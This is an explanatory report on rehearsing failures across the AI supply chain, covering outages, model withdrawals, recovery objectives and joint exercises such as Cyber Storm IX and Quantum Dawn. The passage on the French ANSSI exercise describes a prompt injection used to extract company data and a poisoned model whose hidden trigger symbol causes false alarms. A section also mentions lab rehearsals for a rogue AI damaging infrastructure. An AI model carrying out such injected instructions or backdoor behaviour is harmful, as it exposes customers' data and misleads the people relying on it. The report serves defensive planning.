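# Joint resilience exercises across the AI supply chain: simulations, shared alerts and common measures

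## The AI supply chain, how its failures spread, and what an exercise is

A joint resilience exercise is a planned rehearsal in which two or more independent organisations practise keeping a service running, or restoring it, after something they all depend on has failed.

An artificial intelligence (AI) service often depends on a supplier, or a supplier's supplier. A hospital that uses an AI tool typically buys it from a software company. The software company pays a model provider, an organisation that develops an AI model and offers it to others, usually through an online interface. The model provider runs the model in data centres that often belong to a cloud company, on chips from another firm. The AI supply chain is all the organisations whose products an AI service needs, from hardware supplier through cloud company and model provider to customer. Anyone who builds on or uses somebody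 else's model is a downstream customer, including both the hospital and its software company.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the redundancy and ordinary supply-chain practices that let other industries isolate and correct failures. They say the chains grew out of many separate commercial deals, with little shared planning. If they are right, nobody has a ready-made plan for a failure, and the organisations have to work one out together.

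### One request, from the ward to the chips

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department requests a summary of a patient's record. The hospital's system sends the text to the software supplier, whose program adds instructions and sends everything to the model provider. The model provider checks the supplier's account and usage limit, picks a group of servers with spare capacity and runs the model there. The servers are in a cloud company's data centre and use specialised chips. The summary comes back by the same route, usually within seconds. A bank's assistant for disputed card payments would work in much the same way.

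In a typical arrangement, the organisations along the route have these powers:

| Organisation | Can see | Controls | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Missing, slow or odd summaries | When staff use the tool and what they do without it | Its own network and procedures |
| Software supplier | Errors and delays from the model provider | The instructions, the choice of model, any switch to another | Its own program |
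| Model provider | Load and errors across all its customers, but rarely what a summary was for | Model versions, routing, usage limits, who has access | The model and the software that serves it |
| Cloud company | Power, network and machine health, but not whether a summary is right | Servers, sites, the order in which customers get capacity back | Machines and buildings, if its staff can reach them |
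| Chip and equipment suppliers | Orders and fault reports | Designs, production, who gets deliveries first | Faulty parts, over weeks or months |

The doctor may be the first person to notice a bad summary but is among the people least able to find out what caused it. Hopkins and colleagues note that users can often see little of what happens upstream, although a large enterprise can put real pressure on its suppliers. They also list data providers, whose material is used to train the model, and intermediaries, which adapt or monitor models for other firms and can add steps to the request's route. The doctor's request may never reach either group directly.

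Real routes are more complicated than the table shows. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would serve some Claude subscribers from Colossus 1, a supercomputer near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia graphics cards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceX, which became a competitor of Anthropic as well as a supplier when it acquired xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, earlier that year. Anthropic also rents capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a customer normally can't tell which of these sites answered a given request.

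### Sudden loss of service

A failure can travel down this chain in four ways: sudden loss of service, silent decline in output quality, deliberate withdrawal of a model or service, and gradual hardware shortage. Sudden loss is the easiest to notice, and it happened many times in 2026.

On 12 November Microsoft 365, Microsoft's suite of email, document and workplace services, failed for users in 74 countries and territories. Microsoft reported that the impact lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the company's final report. In its *Post Incident Report* (2026), Microsoft blamed a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers through which users reach Exchange Online, its email service. The defect was exposed only because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat service Teams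 had shifted onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak, a combination Microsoft considers normal. Servers stopped responding under the load, and the service automatically redistributed their traffic. The safeguards that should have contained the problem within a region also failed, and it spread worldwide. No model had to malfunction for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, to go down too, because the faulty gateways were enough.

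Customers had to plan without knowing when the outage would end. On the Friday evening, more than 30 hours after Microsoft began investigating, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Outage* that the company had still given no estimate for full resolution. Microsoft later said the impact had ended that morning, US time. The failed services included Outlook and Teams, which many organisations would have used to warn each other.

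*Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) describes the week of failures that began with that outage. On 13 November a telecommunications failure at US air traffic control centres led to a nationwide ground stop, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights. The software company Workday also had an outage that day. On 16 November United Airlines pilots could not obtain final aircraft weights, and a software bug kept JPMorgan Chase customers out of their accounts for much of the day. Apple's iCloud and payment services failed on 17 November, which Apple attributed to one of its own updates. No attacker caused any of these failures, most did not involve AI, and they appear to be unrelated. They are still a useful corrective to exercise scenarios that assume an attacker or only one failure in a week.

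The cause of the 3 September outages is less clear. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed that morning, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. The obvious suspicion is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several services that seemed independent. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reported that SpaceX had confirmed an outage at its Memphis site and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents capacity in Memphis and attributed its own trouble to an unspecified infrastructure issue, so a shared cause for Claude and Grok is a reasonable guess. The evidence is weaker for ChatGPT. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific Time. Anthropic had reported errors at 6:23, according to the timeline in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic,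 and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Some people on X suggested that users locked out of Claude and Grok had flooded ChatGPT, but OpenAI has not confirmed that. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) concluded that public information had not established a common cause for all three.

Either way, the result for a downstream customer was the same. A company with Claude as its main model and Grok as its fallback would have had neither for much of that morning. A fallback is the substitute model, supplier or manual procedure that an organisation uses when its normal service fails.

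Most of these outages ended within a day. Physical damage cuts off service just as suddenly but takes far longer to repair. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, strikes hit Gulf data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS later confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. At one site the fire department shut off both the mains power and the generators. 404 Media quoted AWS as still waiting for permission to switch them back on, a decision that a hospital or its model provider cannot control through a software contract.

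As a standard precaution, cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, separate data centres that back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region at once, and plans that relied on moving from one zone to another failed. AWS expected a prolonged recovery, Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

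*Reframing Resilience*, a Boston Consulting Group article by Lukic, Yousuf and colleagues (2026), describes a further problem, the "recovery outage". A customer may have spare servers abroad but be unable to use them because the login system, the address directory or the deployment tools sit in the damaged region. Switching to a fallback for an afternoon won't help much, because the customer has to run from another region for days or weeks. It also has to know beforehand whether the law lets its data go there.

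### Silent decline, withdrawal and shortage

Silent decline produces no error message. Suppose the model provider changes the software that serves its model, and from then on one summary in 50 leaves out a drug allergy. Every request still succeeds, so a status page that counts failed requests would show nothing wrong. If the hospital checks 20 random summaries a week, it would find no errors in about two weeks out of three, because the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. The hospital might need a month to become suspicious and longer to persuade its supplier.

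The fault is also hard to trace. Hopkins and colleagues point out that different inputs to an AI system can lead to the same output, so nobody can reliably work back from a bad result to its source. They also note that one system's outputs often become another's inputs. The response is therefore very different from the response to an outage. The software supplier reruns a fixed set of test records and compares the answers with earlier ones, the model provider goes back to the previous version, and the hospital looks for patients whose summaries were wrong, which is still necessary after the technical fault is fixed.

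In a deliberate withdrawal, someone decides to end access to a service that still works. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US government order on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, it disabled both models for every customer. The order gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors in *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The models were back by 1 July, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026), but on 12 June customers could not have known whether to plan for a temporary or permanent loss of access.

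Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the June withdrawal, so an older Claude model was a workable fallback. It might not have been on the morning of 3 September, when several Claude models returned errors at the same time. A withdrawal also involves people who would have no part in responding to an outage. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality, how deeply the models are built into their tools, and what continuity measures they need.

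Replacing a supplier for good takes even longer. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a statement by the US Department of War that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models in the three months or so since the two fell out. The department was keen to show that it had moved on. Even so, a very large customer with a strong motive to switch still had up to a third of the work left after about three months. This may be partly because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, developers build applications around the quirks of a particular model, and those applications are expensive to move to another.

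A hardware shortage develops slowly, so companies may never declare an incident. Forlini (2026) reported that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity, which gives an idea of how much a model provider's service depends on it. A contract doesn't guarantee working machines. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguished capacity that a company has contracted from capacity that has power and permits. Contracts can also end early. According to a SpaceX filing cited by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity until May 2029, but either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice, which is far too little time to build a data centre.

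In a shortage, the hospital would face tighter usage limits, longer waits or higher prices. A second supplier may not help, since it may be short of the same chips. Over months, the hospital and its software supplier can decide which uses come first (emergency summaries before billing letters, for example), move simple tasks to smaller models and reserve capacity early.

### Recovery time, recovery point and impact tolerance

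Planners judge whether an organisation coped with a failure by three limits that they set in advance. Two of these concern systems. The recovery time objective is the time within which an organisation plans to restore a service, and the recovery point objective is the greatest loss of recent data, measured in time, that it plans to accept. The third limit, impact tolerance, concerns the people who need the service. It is the longest or most severe disruption of an important service that is judged acceptable.

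An invented example shows how a service can meet one of these targets and miss another. A large hospital produces 40 record summaries an hour, day and night. It sets a recovery time objective of 2 hours and a recovery point objective of 30 minutes. Its impact tolerance is 6 hours, measured from the failure until no summary is overdue.

The service fails at 09:00. The last saved copy of the data dates from 08:45, so the hospital loses 15 minutes of work, or 10 summaries. The fallback model starts at 10:45, and another 70 summaries have piled up by then. The recovery meets both objectives with time to spare, but 80 summaries are now overdue. The fallback can produce 50 an hour and 40 new requests arrive each hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 10 an hour and takes 8 hours to clear. The last overdue summary appears at 18:45, nine and three quarter hours after the failure and far outside the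 hospital's impact tolerance. If the fallback could produce 60 an hour, it would clear the backlog in 4 hours, by 14:45, just inside the limit.

The result also depends on the chosen end point. Microsoft's November outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes measured to the end of the impact, but almost 36 hours measured to 04:15 UTC on 14 November, when Microsoft declared the incident resolved after working through delayed email.

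### From discussion to live test

The cheapest kind of exercise is a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion of a scenario that doesn't touch any systems. The hospital, its software supplier and the model provider talk through, in person or on a call, what each would do at 09:00, at 10:00 and so on. This can show that two organisations each expect the other to make the first call, or that nobody present has the authority to approve a new supplier. Tabletop exercises suit withdrawals and shortages well because much of the response consists of legal and commercial decisions. They can't show that the response would work. Participants could agree that the hospital would switch to its fallback model without the difference between 50 and 60 summaries an hour ever coming up.

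In a functional exercise, staff perform their real tasks and send real messages while the disruption itself is simulated. The organisers can time how long a warning takes to get from the model provider to the ward, and can discover that an emergency contact has left the company. If they rule out email and Teams for the day, they also learn whether people have another way to reach each other. A functional exercise is probably the best rehearsal for silent decline, since the organisers can put faulty summaries into a practice copy of the system and see who notices. It doesn't show how the machines would behave in a real disruption, because the disruption is simulated.

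A live failover test moves real or copied workload from one system or supplier to another. Only such a test would measure the hospital's recovery time and the speed of its fallback, and it would also show whether the substitute model writes acceptable summaries. Lukic and colleagues urge banks, hospitals and other critical enterprises to test failover to a different region or provider within 90 days and to measure recovery times and data losses. They also want regular drills without the usual management tools.

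A test on real workload can interrupt the service it is supposed to protect, and even the link between recovery systems and live ones can be dangerous, as Workday found in November. Organisers therefore tend to pick a quiet hour and a small share of the traffic, which makes the result look better than it would on a bad day. Customers also can't test a mass switch to a backup supplier on their own. A hospital that switches on a quiet Sunday learns how its second supplier performs when one customer arrives, but not when thousands of others arrive in the same ten minutes.

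## Joint exercises held so far and what they found

### Two American tabletops and a playbook

On 13 June 2024 the US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on an AI security incident. The organiser was the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between industry and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US cyber defence agency. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, discussing a simulated attack on an AI system. According to CISA, the companies taking part included the chip designer Nvidia, the cloud companies Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, the model provider OpenAI and several security firms. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense also took part.

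The participants covered most of the AI supply chain. Customers were the obvious gap, because CISA left the companies that build AI into critical infrastructure for a second session. Critical infrastructure means power, water, hospitals and other services that a country can't do without.

CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, which is normal for a tabletop exercise. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, said the exercise explored current threats and how government and companies could share information about them. He said it also helped CISA learn whom to call at the companies during an AI incident, and helped the companies learn whom to call in government. This result is useful but modest, since 50 people took part over four hours, leaving each an average of less than five minutes to speak.

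For the second session, CISA brought together AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations that were introducing AI into their operations to test a draft playbook for AI security incidents. About 150 specialists attended across the two sessions, so the second was probably larger. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the same objectives for both sessions. These include exploring how participants could share information, examining how companies respond to an incident that unfolds in several stages, and finding weaknesses in their plans. The objectives mention resilience in general terms, but not recovery times or switching to a fallback. CISA has also published scenario material from the series, so organisations that weren't invited can hold the discussion themselves.

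The main product of the exercises was the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. It explains how AI companies and their customers can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information. CISA credited participants in both exercises with shaping the playbook and promised to update it regularly. Testing a draft on its intended users was sensible, but it is hard to judge how much the test changed, because CISA's announcement doesn't mention any step that failed or any passage that participants wanted rewritten.

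The playbook does not seem to have met the need for guidance on responding to AI incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. They ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks suited to AI supply chains as the third most cost-effective way to improve AI security. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services and could gain from its recommendations. A ranking by so few people is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with how little has been published about AI exercises.

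### A compromised supplier in Paris

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, built its exercise around the failure of a supplier. It prepared the exercise for the international AI Action Summit in Paris and scheduled it for the afternoon of 11 February 2025. ANSSI's slides, *AI & Cyber* (2025), describe a fictional supplier that offers a widely used open-source model for office tasks, such as summarising email and searching documents, and proprietary models that it can adapt to a customer's needs.

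Researchers find a flaw in the office model and make it public. Opportunistic attackers exploit the flaw by prompt injection, which means putting instructions into the text a model reads so that it does what the attacker wants. They extract confidential information from several companies, including a fictional finance firm called NovaTrade Capital, and the leaked data later appears online. The firm keeps its sensitive data on ordinary computer systems, which the attackers reach through the AI assistant.

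The second attack has long been under way when the exercise starts. A state-backed group has broken into the supplier and poisoned the training data for one of its proprietary models. The target is a strategic customer, the fictional Northgate International Airport, which uses the model to analyse surveillance video. The model works until the attackers show it a particular symbol, then behaves erratically and raises a false alarm that gradually leads to the airport's evacuation.

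Neither victim could fully repair the damage alone. The airport could switch off the video analysis and send out more guards, but it would need the supplier to find the poisoned data and identify any other customers with the same model. The supplier would already be dealing with the data leak and might mistake the airport's alarm for part of the same attack. A player who hears about both incidents in one afternoon has to work out that there are two attackers with different aims.

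This scenario is closest to silent decline among the four kinds of failure described earlier, because the airport's model gives no error message before it goes wrong. The slides describe the scenario but not how the players performed, so they are more useful for designing an exercise than for judging how ready anyone was.

### The calls that didn't come

CISA ran a far larger exercise, Cyber Storm IX, in April 2024, two months before the Reston meeting, and this one did include customers. It lasted three days and involved over 2,200 people from more than 200 organisations, including more than 100 companies from 12 critical infrastructure sectors, 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states and 11 partner nations. CISA made food and agriculture the main victim, and 30 companies from that sector took part.

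Cyber Storm IX was a functional exercise. Players stayed at their usual workplaces and followed their own procedures, while a control team at CISA's headquarters in Arlington, Virginia, managed the scenario. A control team runs an exercise, releases the injects (pieces of scenario information given to participants at planned moments) and can stop it. Organisations had about eleven players each on average, so a company could involve its customer-care staff, technicians, lawyers, press officers and senior managers. Few of them would have taken part in a four-hour tabletop. The organisers also simulated news and social media, so companies had to deal with an anxious public while still investigating.

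A cloud company secures the underlying infrastructure, but each customer has to secure what it puts there and control who can log in. The scenario began with a fictional group of attackers, the NS9 Snakes, exploiting customers' poor software development and weak login controls. The attackers used a malicious program to move between systems, collect files and gain full administrator access.

In the Cyber Storm IX exercise, cloud companies sent employees to the simulation cell, the team that plays outside organisations, so that customers could ask for help as they would in a real attack. These employees received far fewer inquiries than expected, according to CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). CISA took this to suggest that organisations are slow to contact their cloud company during an attack.

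CISA mentions several explanations that are more innocent. Some organisations had not yet discovered a cloud-related incident when the exercise ended. Others had built up their own response teams and may not have needed help. Many buy cloud services through a reseller or a managed service provider, which runs computer systems on their behalf. These customers often have no direct contact at the cloud company and would normally call the intermediary. Organisers can't tell which explanations apply from the number of calls alone. They would also have to record when each organisation found the problem, whether it needed help and whom it called first.

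For an AI service, relying on intermediaries is probably the most worrying of these explanations. In the earlier hospital example, a call from the ward has to pass through the software supplier and the model provider before it reaches anyone who can repair a server. CISA points out that intermediaries can also help, because they may know the cloud company's tools and procedures better than the customer does.

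Customers had also misjudged what the cloud company could do for them. Many were surprised by how little it can see of a customer's data and workload. Before the exercise, most participants hadn't studied their service level agreements, the contract terms that set out what support they are entitled to. Several organisations realised only during a simulated lockout that they didn't know how long it would take to regain access to an account or what documents the cloud company would demand, though they could have looked this up beforehand.

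Participants also had trouble communicating within and between organisations. Some found that their main method of contact didn't work during the incident and that they had no backup on record. Many struggled to identify the right person at another organisation. Participants recommended that response plans list outside contacts and when to call them, and name several backup methods of communication. Microsoft's November 2026 outage, which took down Outlook and Teams together, would have been a hard test of such plans.

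Participants, including members of the US intelligence community, also agreed that government officials took too long to decide how widely they could share information, much of which was already public or had come from companies.

CISA drew these findings from observers' notes, questionnaires and discussions after the exercise. They are good evidence of what surprised people, but weaker evidence of how quickly anyone responded. CISA also concludes that cloud companies meet their information-sharing responsibilities during widespread incidents, but it cites their legal duties and earlier warnings, such as those about a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, rather than anything that happened during the three days of play.

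### Several crises at once

Financial firms have held joint exercises for much longer than AI companies. SIFMA, the trade association for broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers in the US, began its Quantum Dawn series in 2011. According to SIFMA (2026), nearly 1,000 people from more than 100 institutions took part in the eighth round, held from 4 to 6 November 2025. They came from financial firms, central banks, regulators, law enforcement and other public bodies. The consulting firm Protiviti developed and oversaw the simulation with SIFMA.

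The scenario combined four disruptions:

- a Category 5 hurricane
- a cut in a transatlantic cable
- an outage at a financial market infrastructure, one of the shared organisations that markets depend on to complete trades and payments
- a state-backed cyberattack through a previously unknown software flaw.

Participants worked through a scenario in a tabletop exercise, with discussions inside each firm, live polls and expert panels. Artificial intelligence came up as a tool for attackers and defenders, but the scenario did not include the loss of an AI service.

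SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2026) reports that the cable cut was the most challenging part and describes this as a sign of how much the sector depends on a few telecommunications and technology routes. AI customers could easily have the same problem. A bank in London may have contracts with two model providers and still reach both through the same cable.

SIFMA also concluded that essential staff need better credentials for getting to work during a physical emergency. When the strikes hit Gulf data centres four months later, AWS had to wait for the authorities' permission before restoring power at one site. Planners who think only about software would probably miss this sort of delay.

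Another recommendation was to practise disconnecting and reconnecting. When attackers break into a supplier, its customers may cut their links within minutes. Someone then has to decide when it is safe to reconnect, and different customers may want different proof. The airport in the French scenario would face this decision before switching its surveillance model back on.

The overall verdict was that the sector has "healthy self-confidence" in its ability to respond. This deserves some caution because SIFMA assessed preparedness through polls, which measure how prepared people feel. A firm can say it is ready for a cable cut without ever having sent a payment by another route. SIFMA itself called for more regular and realistic exercises to narrow the gap between planning and execution.

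Fourteen years after the first Quantum Dawn exercise, one of SIFMA's next steps is to build and maintain a global directory or an emergency notification system. Participants in CISA's exercises also had difficulty knowing whom to call. Contact lists are easy to neglect because they go out of date whenever somebody changes jobs.

The previous round, Quantum Dawn VII in November 2023, had a scenario closer to the AI supply chain. A data problem disabled a fictional supplier that firms around the world relied on to trade US government debt and related short-term loans. The supplier ran in the cloud, so the firms also depended on its cloud provider. SIFMA now says it will support efforts to understand such "fourth-party" links.

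PostTrade 360 describes one of SIFMA's annual industry tests, in which exchanges, clearing agencies, payment platforms and market data providers operated from backup sites and used their recovery systems. Organisations covered by Regulation SCI, a US rule for important market systems, carried out compulsory disaster recovery exercises alongside it, including simulated trading days. The JCDC's AI sessions included no equivalent operational tests.

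### Losing a cloud company

Two exercises in finance directly rehearsed the loss of a cloud company. The first, held in the Asia-Pacific region on 6 November 2024, simulated a large public cloud outage. It was organised by the Financial Sector Cloud Resilience Forum, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore had set up in April 2023. The forum meets twice a year to discuss cloud risks, according to Fintech News Singapore, so the regulators and cloud companies already knew one another.

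Finextra lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as the cloud companies that took part. The financial authorities included the Bank of Japan, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the central banks of Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Three competing cloud companies rarely join the same exercise, and having them together is useful because customers of one will often look to another when theirs fails. The list includes no commercial banks, so the participants could discuss what regulators would ask of a cloud company but couldn't find out whether a bank's staff would know what to do.

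The published lesson is very general. Vincent Loy of the Singapore authority, who chairs the forum, said in a statement carried by Markets Media that both sides had gained a better understanding of how to coordinate their response and recovery. Other regions will find it hard to learn from that without knowing which arrangements worked badly.

The second exercise was an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider, held in the UK in October 2026. It was run by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a partnership between the financial authorities and industry that the Bank of England set up in 2015. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported the exercise but did not list the participants or give any findings. The exercise was probably the latest in the SIMEX series, since the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience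 Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2026 test of cloud disruption that is "aligned to SIMEX26". The Bank plans to publish the main findings of that test in summer 2027.

An earlier round, SIMEX 22, lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms as well as the authorities, according to Markets Media's *SIMEX 22 Tests UK Financial Sector’s resilience*. The 2024 round simulated an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole financial sector would have to shut down and restart. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) explains that these exercises also test the Sector Response Framework, the industry's standing arrangement for a joint response. Each round can therefore build on the last even when the scenario changes completely.

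British banks also had a real cloud failure that October. King (2026), in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, reported on 20 October that customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those with problems. Published accounts don't give the day of the simulation, so it is unclear whether the banks had already rehearsed. If they had, comparing the two would be more useful than most after-action reports, because the organisers could check whether the people who answered promptly in the simulation also did so in a real, unscheduled failure.

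### Exercises among public authorities

Some exercises involve only the authorities. On 18 May 2026 the Group of Seven (G7) completed an exercise on cross-border coordination, according to the US Treasury (2026). It simulated a large cyberattack across all G7 jurisdictions, and the US Treasury lists finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities as participants. The organisers used it to test improvements suggested by earlier simulations and workshops, which is a better use of a repeat exercise than only changing the scenario.

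The UK authorities planned a similar exercise for December 2026 on how they would coordinate responses to simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI (the most capable models). On 28 November, Business Quarter still described it as scheduled. As of 5 December, there was no public report that it had taken place.

The plan reflects a fear that AI will make attacks worse. According to UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, the Bank of England warned in its July assessment that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. In research by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the following two years. The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test.

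An exercise on simultaneous incidents is well suited to this fear, because an attacker with a capable model could attack many banks on the same day. The authorities would then have to decide which bank to help first and who speaks to the public. But even without an attack, a bank can lose an AI service it relies on, as customers of Claude and Grok did on 3 September. Nothing in the published description of the December exercise suggests that it covers such outages. The Bank's Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, launched in July, could be a place to raise the question. Business Quarter lists the forum's members as financial institutions with access to advanced models, regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre, but does not mention the companies that develop the models.

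### Private rehearsals at the model providers

The model providers have been rehearsing by themselves. Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately preparing for a catastrophe caused by AI. Tom's Hardware's summary of that report, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, describes scenarios in which a rogue AI damages critical infrastructure such as financial services, telecommunications, power or water. It compares these scenarios to the Pentagon's nuclear war games and adds that many industry experts expect a major AI incident within six to twelve months.

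These rehearsals deal with the fallout from such an event, not with keeping a customer's service running. But a provider that believes one of its models is causing harm might switch it off for everyone at once, and the hospital would then lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did in June. Because the rehearsals are private, the hospital can't know whether the provider has thought about how much notice to give, or which uses it would try to keep going.

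### Which parts of the chain took part

None of the exercises described here covered the supply chain from hardware supplier to end customer. The first JCDC session included a chip designer (Nvidia), cloud companies and a model provider, but not the critical infrastructure companies. Its scenario was a cyberattack, so Nvidia's presence doesn't mean that anyone practised responding to a chip shortage. The second session added the critical infrastructure companies, but CISA hasn't said whether a chip supplier took part.

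The scenarios also have gaps. The American and French AI exercises were both about attacks, while the exercises on ordinary cloud outages took place in finance and did not focus on AI. None of the published scenarios covered a government order to withdraw a model or a hardware shortage lasting months, though both would suit a low-cost tabletop exercise.

In the table, "not named" means that the published descriptions cited above do not identify a participant from that layer. For the exercises outside AI, "customers" means organisations that depend on cloud companies or other shared suppliers.

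| Exercise | Method | Hardware supplier | Cloud company | Model provider | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm IX, April 2024 | Functional exercise | No role in the scenario | Staff in the simulation cell | No role in the scenario | More than 100 companies in 12 sectors |
| First JCDC AI exercise, June 2024 | Tabletop exercise | Nvidia | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft | OpenAI | Critical infrastructure left for the second session |
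| Second JCDC AI exercise, 2024 | Tabletop exercise | Not named | Not named | AI companies, not named individually | Critical infrastructure organisations |
| Asia-Pacific cloud exercise, November 2024 | Crisis management exercise | Not named | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure | Not named | Not named; financial authorities took part |
| ANSSI exercise, February 2025 | Crisis management exercise | No role in the scenario | No role in the scenario | Fictional AI supplier | Fictional airport and finance firm |
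| Quantum Dawn VIII, November 2025 | Tabletop exercise, discussions and polls | Not named | Not named | Not named | Financial firms |
| G7 exercise, May 2026 | Simulation among authorities | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named; financial authorities took part |
| CMORG simulation, October 2026 | Industry-wide simulation | Not named | Not named, although the scenario disrupted one | Not named | UK financial sector |

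## Getting the organisations to take part

The organisers of a joint exercise have to persuade companies to rehearse their failures in front of customers, suppliers and sometimes competitors, and most companies can find a good reason to decline.

### Why companies stay away

One obstacle is the number of customers. A model provider with 5,000 business customers that rehearsed with a different one every working day would need about 20 years to reach them all, and would have much the same conversation each time. A very large customer might get a private exercise by writing it into the contract, but a hospital that buys its AI tool from a software company usually has no contract with the model provider.

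Companies also worry about what they would give away. A realistic exercise reveals how much spare capacity a provider has, which customers it would restore first and how long its last recovery really took. This information is valuable to competitors, who may have to take part. For example, a rehearsal of a failure at SpaceX's Memphis site would need both SpaceX and its rival Anthropic. Customers face a similar risk. A bank that tells its model provider it has no fallback also reveals that it can't easily leave, which weakens its bargaining position when the contract comes up for renewal.

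In *Thoughts*, josephtlucas, a participant in the 2024 American AI tabletop, argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem. Companies may withhold information because they think the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, rather than because they lack channels. This may be especially likely in a group that contains their customers, competitors and suppliers. *Thoughts* praises the exercise and wants more like it, but suggests asking what each organisation lacks and setting much more detailed rules about who tells what to whom.

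Even when information sharing is a main objective of an exercise, an invitation to "share information" offers a hospital very little. The organiser could give both the hospital and the model provider something they don't have by inviting the hospital to find out whether the provider can warn the ward within 30 minutes that summaries are unsafe, and what evidence the provider needs from the ward to confirm the fault.

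Someone also has to pay for the exercise. Suppose it costs £300,000 and leads the provider to fix a fault that would have cost each of 20 customers £40,000. Together the customers save £800,000, but none would spend £300,000 to save £40,000. If they split the bill, each pays £15,000 to save £40,000. Each would save even more by not taking part while the other 19 pay, because the provider will fix the fault for everybody. A customer that doesn't take part misses only the practice for its own staff, so organisers should probably emphasise the practice more than the repairs when they invite customers.

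### Rehearsing with a sample

The usual remedy is a pooled exercise, in which a supplier rehearses once with a group of customers who represent the rest. Pooling can work on a large scale. SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VII drew more than 1,000 participants from over 170 financial institutions in more than 20 countries, according to Protiviti's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VII After Action Report*. An exercise built around one supplier can be much smaller.

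UK law now requires the suppliers that matter most to the country's financial system, known as critical third parties, to take part in pooled exercises. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Critical Third Parties sourcebook* (2025) requires each of them to keep an incident management playbook, a written plan for handling a failure, and to rehearse it with a representative sample of the financial firms it serves.

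In the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), a joint policy statement, the regulators rejected a consultation respondent's proposal that suppliers test internally and just keep their customers informed. They reasoned that an internal test gives the supplier no feedback from the firms that would suffer in a real incident. A bank's own tests of what it keeps in the cloud have the opposite weakness, because the cloud company doesn't take part. Cyber Storm IX supports the regulators' reasoning, since its cloud companies learned that customers rarely called them, which they could hardly have discovered by rehearsing alone.

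Choosing a sample of firms is harder. UK Finance (2024) welcomed tests that involve customers but said how firms are selected needed more thought, and other respondents asked who would decide what counted as representative. The regulators gave no formula. A supplier should open the exercise to every firm that uses its most important services, but may then pick a sample with help from independent experts or an industry group.

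For a model provider, the mix of customers probably matters more than the number. The sample should include customers who buy directly and those who buy through a software company, firms with and without a fallback, and at least one small organisation with nobody on duty at night. A larger sample still helps to reveal common faults. If one customer in ten has an out-of-date emergency contact, a random sample of 12 has about a 72% chance of including at least one such customer, compared with about 93% for a sample of 25.

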